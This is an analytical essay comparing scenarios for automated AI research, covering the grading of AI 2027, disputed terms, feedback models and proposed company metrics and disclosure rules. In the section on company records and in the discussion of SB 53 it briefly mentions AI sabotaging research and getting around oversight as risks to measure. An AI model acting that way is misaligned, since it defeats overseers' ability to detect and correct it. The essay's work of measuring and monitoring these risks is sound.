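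The writers also thought AI might, by 2027 or 2028, beat human experts on every capability test that companies had cited in their reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. AI's weakness at using computers, the workshop's own example, could therefore last for years without being much evidence against either camp.

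The two sides disagree about what high test scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests are poor measures of the jobs they are meant to represent, so an AI that fixes the software bugs in a test better than any human may still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They treat some tests of research skills as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

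Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar difference among forecasters. People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But someone can predict equally fast gains and still expect such AI to arrive late if they don't think the scores measure progress towards it. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland's forecasts and those of the company Mechanize. A surprisingly high score should change Lifland's forecast much more than Mechanize's.

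The agreement in the joint article is looser than it appears, because much of it concerns what is possible or wouldn't be surprising. Two people can agree that something is possible when one gives it a 10% chance and the other 60%. If it happens, the second person's view should gain a lot of support. The three *AI 2027* writers also only just agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

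Lifland made a related objection when Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts that the two views "do not diverge" until strong AGI. Taken literally, that would mean no evidence before then could favor either view. Lifland expects plenty of evidence to appear earlier, though people will have to interpret it carefully and look for more. He worries that they won't change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence. Newman agreed he had overstated the point and changed his sentence to say the views don't diverge "much".

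### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes unusually many dated predictions, so its accuracy can be checked. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published a first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, and it concluded that overall progress was about 65% as fast.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
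|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and placed the takeoff of AI research in 2027, starting 21 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

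The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, where growth was mostly on schedule. The writers thought this gave compute too much weight, so they first averaged within each category. The result for time horizons on coding tasks also depends on the baseline. They had grown at 66% of the speed shown in a graph published with *AI 2027*, but the graph contained an error. They were slightly ahead, at 104%, of a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's dates.

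Newman read the same assessment much less favourably. He argued that the most important part of the scenario is uplift to AI software research, which scored only 17%. In his view, the 65% mostly reflected things that are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world, such as test scores and data-centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading. When they wrote *AI 2027*, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's experiment, in which AI slowed programmers down, hadn't come out yet. Kokotajlo and Lifland later lowered their estimate for early 2025 but graded themselves against the original one.

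The choice of starting point can change the score a lot, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a scenario began with an uplift of 1.3 and predicted 1.6 by the time of the grading. The revised estimate is that uplift began at 1.05 and has reached 1.35. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05 instead of 0.3, which gives a score of 17%. But it has risen by the full 0.3 from the corrected starting point, exactly as fast as predicted.

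Newman accepted the clarification and corrected his post. His underlying point still has some force, though, because a forecast that starts from the wrong level is wrong about something important. How important depends on how uplift grows. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a simple model of coding uplift, in which the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an "automated coder" would arrive when coding was 20 times as fast. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

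With these values, the excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the excess would have to rise from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months. So even a very large mistake about the current level delays the automated coder by only about two years, provided the doubling continues. Someone who expects a bottleneck doubts that it will. As in the example with invented shares of research, growth towards a low ceiling can look the same at first as growth without one.

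The August update also revised the grade. Progress now seemed to be 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The update changed part of the method by dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. This removed one of the clearest misses, the coding-test prediction, though it is reasonable to give recent evidence more weight. The scenario's section on mid-2026 had been less accurate than the section before it. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects, which didn't appear to have happened.

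In the same update, three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The writers admit that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs, though they tried not to look at the results beforehand. This possible bias matters because some inputs, such as current uplift, are educated guesses.

A reader of Newman's post raised a more basic objection to the exercise. In *AI 2027*, AI improves more or less normally until early 2027, then suddenly becomes able to do most office work. Predicting the first stage correctly doesn't show that the second will happen, especially as the opposing camp expected much of the first stage too. The *AI 2027* writers seem to accept some of this. They wrote in February that it would probably be hard to be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin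 in 2027.

Even revenue, which is easy to measure, doesn't settle much. Kokotajlo argued that it is closely connected to what AI can do in the real world, and that it had overtaken the scenario's prediction since the February grading. Newman agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but he thought it was extraordinarily low for AI as capable as the test scores implied. This suggested to him that companies were having trouble putting AI to use. Nobody knows how much revenue AI of a given ability should earn, so we can't use revenue to judge between them.

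### Disputes about words

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because people use the same words for different things. "Recursive self-improvement" has a loose meaning and a strict one, and Cunningham and Whitfill's note for METR adds a third in between. The last column of the table applies each meaning to Anthropic's research in late 2026.

| Meaning | Who uses it | Was it happening at Anthropic? |
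|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to better AI | Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk | Yes |
| Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential | Nathan Lambert | Nobody has shown it |
| AI improves itself with full autonomy | Favaro and Clark | No |

Cunningham and Whitfill decided not to use the term technically. They ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

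Unclear terms also make it hard to hold people to their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their 2025 guide that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement. Somebody already had in Karpathy's sense of the term, but nobody has yet in Favaro and Clark's. Critics can't use the concession against Narayanan and Kapoor until both sides agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement.

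"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. In this debate it usually means that AI compresses years of progress into months, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. If software became a thousand times better in a year and then levelled off, that would be an explosion by the usual definition but not by theirs. Someone who tells a policymaker that an explosion is impossible may mean only that capabilities can't become infinite in a finite time.

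Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "automatability" from automation. Research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers at that point, because regulation requires it or organisations change slowly, so their presence doesn't prove that AI couldn't do the work.

People disagree even about the current diffusion of AI, meaning its spread through society. In the same guide, AI as Normal Technology describes a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important questions are how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Both figures can be correct, since the first measures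 access and the second measures use. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out.

This problem is the easiest to solve, because people who expect different futures can still agree on a word's definition or stop using the word.

### When it is reasonable to keep a view

Explaining away a surprise can be honest. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory and suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They used this idea to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. The oddity was there because Newton's theory was slightly wrong.

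The assumption about Neptune was good because it led to a new prediction that could have failed. Assumptions about AI should meet the same standard. If poor software explains weak computer use, models should improve quickly once they have better software. Someone who gives this explanation should say how long they would wait for the improvement and what they would conclude if it never came. They should also adjust their forecast for the surprise right away, for example by becoming a little less confident or predicting a later date. People are evading the evidence when they add a new assumption after every failure and remain just as sure as before.

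The explosion scenario is easy to defend against contrary evidence, because its definition allows for bottlenecks that AI soon overcomes. Any slowdown fits unless "soon" is given a number. The AI Futures Project has done better. During 2025 its forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. In a reply to a reader under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them also described in advance some evidence that would change the forecast. The forecaster wrote that very obvious faster-than-exponential growth in METR's time horizons would be a reason to expect automation much sooner, and that solid studies of uplift would be even better evidence.

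The weak point is how they use the grades. If events roughly follow the scenario but more slowly, they stretch its timeline, as they did with the 65% figure. They could do the same at 40% or 20%. Their method allows for events taking a completely different course, but it doesn't specify how slow progress would have to be before they dropped the scenario instead of postponing it.

People who expect a fizzle can dismiss any acceleration as a spurt that will soon end. They may be right, but even an explosion would have to end, so predicting an eventual slowdown is not enough. Their claim becomes testable only when they say what will run out. For example, someone who attributes an acceleration to more efficient low-level code, and thinks its efficiency can double only once more, should abandon that explanation if the gains go far beyond one doubling.

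A sceptic who relies on Amdahl's law can always point to another bottleneck. Someone who used to argue that AI couldn't write useful research code may now argue that it lacks research taste. The new argument could be correct, but the sceptic should be less confident in it, because the same kind of reasoning has already failed once. Sceptics argue more fairly if they name the bottleneck beforehand and estimate how much it will limit the overall pace. A person who expected AI's share of the work to stop at 80%, and raises the limit to 95% when the share reaches 85%, made a wrong prediction and should admit it. Newman set a good example when he withdrew part of his argument against *AI 2027* after readers found a flaw in it, while keeping his doubts about the dates.

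The expanding pie is the hardest of the four scenarios to test because its defenders don't have to say which new tasks will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis is hard to test for a similar reason. They admit that it seems almost tautological to people who share their assumptions. Interest in their essay grew after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and they objected that this made no sense. They had predicted that AI would change society slowly even if its capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them.

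This is consistent, and they took the position before GPT-5 appeared. But if disappointing models don't support their thesis, the thesis can't be used to predict whether AI research will slow down either. They have made some predictions that could fail, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. To test the expanding pie, its defenders would need to make a similar prediction about research, perhaps that AI will take at least a year to learn most of the new tasks. If AI then learned them within weeks, the defenders could no longer answer by pointing to the next set of tasks.

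## What evidence would tell the scenarios apart

A prediction can test a scenario only if a rival scenario predicts something else. The next table compares the four scenarios' predictions about five things companies could measure. Unmarked entries come from the descriptions by Toner and colleagues or from the models of the feedback loop. Entries marked "inferred" follow from a scenario's logic, and its defenders might dispute them.

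| Observable | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the current task list | Rises to 100% | Keeps rising, perhaps to 100% | Stops well short of 100% | Stays below 100% because new tasks keep appearing |
| What human researchers work on | Less and less of anything | A shrinking share of the work | The same few tasks, year after year (inferred) | Tasks that didn't exist a few years earlier |
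| Speed of software progress with compute held fixed | Many times the old speed, and rising | May jump at first, then falls back | Faster, up to a fairly low limit (inferred) | Anything from modest to very fast (inferred) |
| Time that each doubling of software quality takes | Gets shorter | Gets longer | Gets shorter until automation stalls, then steady or longer (inferred) | Irregular: longer when new human work appears, shorter when AI learns it (inferred) |
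| Split of research spending among people, experiments and running AI | People's share falls towards zero (inferred) | People's share falls (inferred) | The scarce input, people or experiments, takes a growing share (inferred) | People keep a large share (inferred) |

No single row separates every pair of scenarios.

| Observable | Separates | Doesn't separate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of tasks | Explosion and fizzle from the other two | Explosion from fizzle, or Amdahl's law from expanding pie |
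| Human work | Every pair except one | Explosion from fizzle |
| Speed with fixed compute | Explosion from Amdahl's law, and in time from fizzle | Expanding pie from anything |
| Time per doubling | Explosion from fizzle | Amdahl's law from explosion early on, or from fizzle later |
| Spending | Explosion and fizzle from expanding pie | Explosion from fizzle |

Records of what people work on and of doubling times would together distinguish all four scenarios from each other. But both records would have to be kept for years, because the scenarios look much alike at first.

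### Tests of what AI can do

Toner and colleagues suggest three kinds of indicators: measures of broad abilities, tests of specific research skills, and signs from inside AI companies. The measures and tests can give early warning, because AI has to be able to do a task before a company can rely on it for that task. Signs from inside companies may come late, but they show how AI performs in real use, which the measures and tests don't.

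Under broad abilities, they ask whether AI can do tasks that take people months, handle messy tasks, and learn new facts and skills as it works. They rate evidence on all of these as especially valuable, but only the length of tasks AI can complete as easy to track now. Messy tasks and learning on the job matter most for the expanding pie scenario, because new human work will last longer if AI is bad at both.

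They arrange tests of research skills on a ladder:

1. Engineering, such as writing and debugging code, managing clusters of chips and designing new ones.
2. Experiments, from setting them up to analysing the data.
3. Ideas, meaning what to try next and what the results imply.
4. Strategy, which includes setting directions and running whole research campaigns.

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of several tests for engineering, a few for experiments, and none for ideas or strategy. A realistic test of strategy would need a company's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and any public substitute may already be in models' training data. This helps explain why evidence about AI's ability to handle ideas and strategy may come only shortly before full automation.

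As a partial solution, they suggest timing how long AI takes to master each successive research skill. Suppose AI masters experiments 18 months after engineering, and ideas 12 months after that. We might then expect it to master strategy within another year. But nobody knows whether the skills increase evenly in difficulty, and people who expect AI to stall think strategy is much harder than the others. A long delay before one of the earlier skills would probably be more informative than fast progress, because it would be direct evidence that some research skills are much harder to automate.

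Companies can build better tests from their own records. Anthropic, for example, compared its models' suggestions with researchers' decisions at 129 unhelpful turns. This roughly tests the ideas rung, but outsiders can't repeat it without the data.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks. This would test Narayanan's claim that people using AI can do better than AI alone. If mixed teams lost their advantage on one task after another, his case for lasting human work would be much weaker. The main obstacle is cost, since the test needs skilled researchers and careful rules for how they work with the AI.

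### Records from inside companies

The comparison of teams is one of 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose. Some of them measure human oversight instead of progress.

| How companies would collect it | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute needed to reach a fixed score |
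| Surveys | Staff's AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Monitoring of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; AI's attempts to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of compute; compute's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

A company could track how its researchers spend their time by having AI classify what is on their screens. The proposed categories already include directing AI and reviewing its output. This would help separate Amdahl's law from the expanding pie, provided the software could identify new kinds of work rather than assign them to old categories. It would still miss ideas that researchers have away from their screens. Surveys can also miss work, because researchers may stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job,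 and questions about old tasks won't reveal new ones.

Toner and colleagues also list changes in the tasks that make up AI research as an indicator, but mark it as neither especially valuable nor especially easy to collect. It probably deserves a higher rating, because no other indicator on their list distinguishes Amdahl's law from the expanding pie as directly.

Records of spending are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Compute's share of the research budget rises when agents replace people, but also when a company pays for a larger training run. A breakdown of compute by use would help distinguish these causes. Toner and colleagues suggest also comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed by people and how much goes to experiments designed by AI. If a company's leaders gave half of this compute to AI's experiments, they would be showing real confidence in AI's research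 taste.

A growing workforce doesn't rule out an explosion a year or two later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring for as long as the work that still needs people slows down the rest.

Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for the sake of an experiment. The closest substitute for holding compute fixed is to measure how much compute a new model needs to match an old model's score. This measure can show that software is improving but fail to reveal a ceiling on performance. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a test might fall every year while the best possible score stayed at 75%.

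The metrics may also change little at the most important moment. If people are the bottleneck because they still do 5% of the work, automating that 5% removes the bottleneck but raises AI's share by only five percentage points. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that progress could accelerate dramatically after such a small change, and that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

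### Whether improvements multiply

A company can speed up its research by adding people and chips, so fast progress isn't enough to identify an explosion. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes measuring whether each improvement leads to a bigger one. His reproduction number resembles the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = gain × share that gets through / hardening

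The gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Only a share of the gain is realized, because AI's work may fail evaluation or wait for human review. Hardening is how much productivity falls as the easy improvements run out. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. The requirement that the number be above 1 is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

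To use invented numbers, suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 30%, but only half of that gain is realized, and further research becomes 10% harder.

| Gain | Share that gets through | Hardening | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 50% | 25% | 0.6 |

The last two rows give the same result for different reasons. In the second row, improvements get stuck before reaching the next model, as Amdahl's law would predict. In the third, they reach the next model but become harder to find, as in a fizzle. A company could tell which was happening only by measuring each part separately.

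Even a reproduction number above 1 can be hard to notice. However much research the company does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most that number each cycle. At 1.1, with two cycles a year, the effect grows by at most 21% a year, which could easily go unnoticed while the company is also buying chips and hiring.

Feedback can matter a great deal even when the number stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to his "superintelligence" threshold from 96 years to 74. The simulations aren't forecasts, because he had to assume the strength of the gain and the hardening, which no data determine.

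Improvements also spread between companies. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone and each contributes 0.4 to the other, the number for the pair is 1.1. Evaluators inside one company could therefore find weak feedback there while the industry accelerated.

### Experiments on labour, compute and scale

Labour and compute have grown together for years, so past data can't show how much extra labour would help without extra compute. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments in their article on returns to research, and Whitfill later helped propose one in a paper by Cunningham and colleagues. A company would randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress.

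That would be expensive, so the paper suggests two alternatives. The company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey is the cheapest option but probably the least informative. The next table shows how much total research input rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weight on each. As before, σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

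| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

If labour doubles, the scenarios' predictions are too close for any manager's guess to distinguish, but if it grows 100-fold, they differ by a factor of 15. A company could test this by running 100 times as many agents, an increase it couldn't make by hiring people for an experiment. The result would apply only to that generation of agents, and later ones might benefit more from being run in large numbers.

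A similar experiment could estimate r. Agents would try to make one training task more efficient with a fixed amount of compute, and researchers would record the total effort at each doubling of efficiency. If the total grew by a factor of 1.7 per doubling, from 1,000 agent-hours to 1,700 and then 2,890, r would be about 1.3. If it tripled each time, r would be about 0.6. Easy gains might run out much sooner on one small task than in AI research as a whole, so the experiment would need several tasks of different sizes.

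Researchers also need to know whether small experiments predict results at frontier scale, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider unsettled. They cite a comparison between the transformer and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at one small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. The smaller experiment showed which design was better but understated its advantage at the larger scale by a factor of about four.

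A company could use its own archive to test whether the smallest useful experiment grows along with the largest models. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes would look at small experiments on 100 past ideas and predict which ones had helped at full scale. The company would repeat the test for each generation of models. If the smallest useful experiment grows with the models, Whitfill and Wu's case for a compute bottleneck becomes much stronger.

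### What companies could publish

Companies already have some of the most useful evidence in their accounts, so getting it doesn't require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues listed the data they want and think companies could feasibly share.

| Quantity | Problem with public data | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Training compute is uncertain for models since 2024 | Compute used to train recent models |
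| Research staff | Headcounts include people who don't do research | Numbers by role and seniority |
| Compute for experiments | Its share of total research spending and its uses are unclear | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI on research | No data | Spending by research area over time |
| Effect of better AI on research | Mostly staff's own estimates | Randomised trials; AI's results on real training problems |
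| AI's weaknesses as a researcher | No agreed way to describe them | Interviews with staff |

It would be more useful to know what share of technical advances AI produces than what share of the code it writes, but a company would have to decide who deserves credit for each advance.

The missing figure for spending on running AI could change the estimate of r considerably. Cunningham and colleagues' value of about 1 assumes that running AI is still a small part of research spending. Suppose compute for running AI on research now grows 100-fold a year, while people, experiments and software efficiency still triple. The implied r is then 0.97 if running AI takes 1% of research spending, 0.76 if it takes 10%, and 0.51 if it takes 30%.

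The same figure allows a rough check on whether feedback can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more point on Epoch's index is equivalent to having about 16% to 35% more automated researchers. Under their formula, total research effort rises by roughly this gain multiplied by the share of spending that goes to running AI. That increase would reach the threshold of about 15% per point only if running AI took between half and all of the research budget.

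This calculation relies on old estimates and assumes that companies divide their budgets ideally, so the threshold could be very inaccurate. But if a company disclosed that it spent only 5% of its research budget on running AI, it would be harder to believe that feedback from AI was already sustaining an acceleration there.

### Who could collect the data

Most of what the public knows comes from information that companies release voluntarily. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say companies published a lot of useful data over six months but could release much more. Toner and colleagues give several reasons for the gaps: measurement costs money, the results may help competitors, and companies may prefer to publish whatever supports the story they tell investors. A company that feared regulation, on the other hand, might understate how much it had automated.

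Existing laws do little to make companies disclose this evidence. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can do this without revealing how much of its research AI does or how fast its software is improving. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Toner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

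Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Companies could give governments sensitive figures in confidence, such as how they split their compute, and the public could see totals for the industry. Workshop participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some with government experience said companies already shared information informally. A strict rule might give company lawyers more control over what staff disclose, and it could lock in indicators that soon become outdated.

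Employees are another source of evidence. Most whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, but a company might not break any law by automating its research faster than it could oversee it. SB 53 includes protections designed for employees of frontier companies.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check its figures directly. Chan and colleagues compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

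METR's assessment of Anthropic, published that November, shows what such access can produce, though METR must have started its eleven weeks of work before either promise. Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, so the public still has to trust METR's judgement. Embedded evaluators would do more to settle the wider dispute if they could publish a few agreed figures every quarter, such as the split of spending and how long the latest doubling took.

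### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Better data won't settle much if people can decide afterwards what the data mean. A useful forecast specifies the measurement, the definitions, the date, who will judge the result, and a probability. To forecast AI's share of research tasks, for example, forecasters have to save the task list now and agree on how to add new tasks.

Suppose defenders of two scenarios each gave a probability for the same events by the end of 2028. The figures here are invented.

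| Event | First forecaster | Second forecaster | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the next three doublings of software efficiency takes less time than the one before | Explosion: 60% | Fizzle: 15% | Odds shift 4 to 1 towards explosion | Odds shift about 2 to 1 towards fizzle |
| Researchers spend at least a third of their time on tasks missing from the 2026 list | Expanding pie: 70% | Amdahl's law: 20% | Odds shift 3.5 to 1 towards expanding pie | Odds shift about 2.7 to 1 towards Amdahl's law |

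One result that shifts the odds by 4 to 1 provides about as much evidence as ten of the weak observations in the previous section, to which the two sides assigned probabilities of 80% and 70%. The forecasters only have to find an event to which they assign very different probabilities, as Carlini urged the others to do at the workshop. They can do this without agreeing on a theory of AI research.

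People who date their predictions also can't postpone them far without becoming less confident. For example, someone might give an explosion an 80% chance, with 60% by the end of 2030 and 20% later. If 2030 ends without one, that chance should fall from 80% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%.
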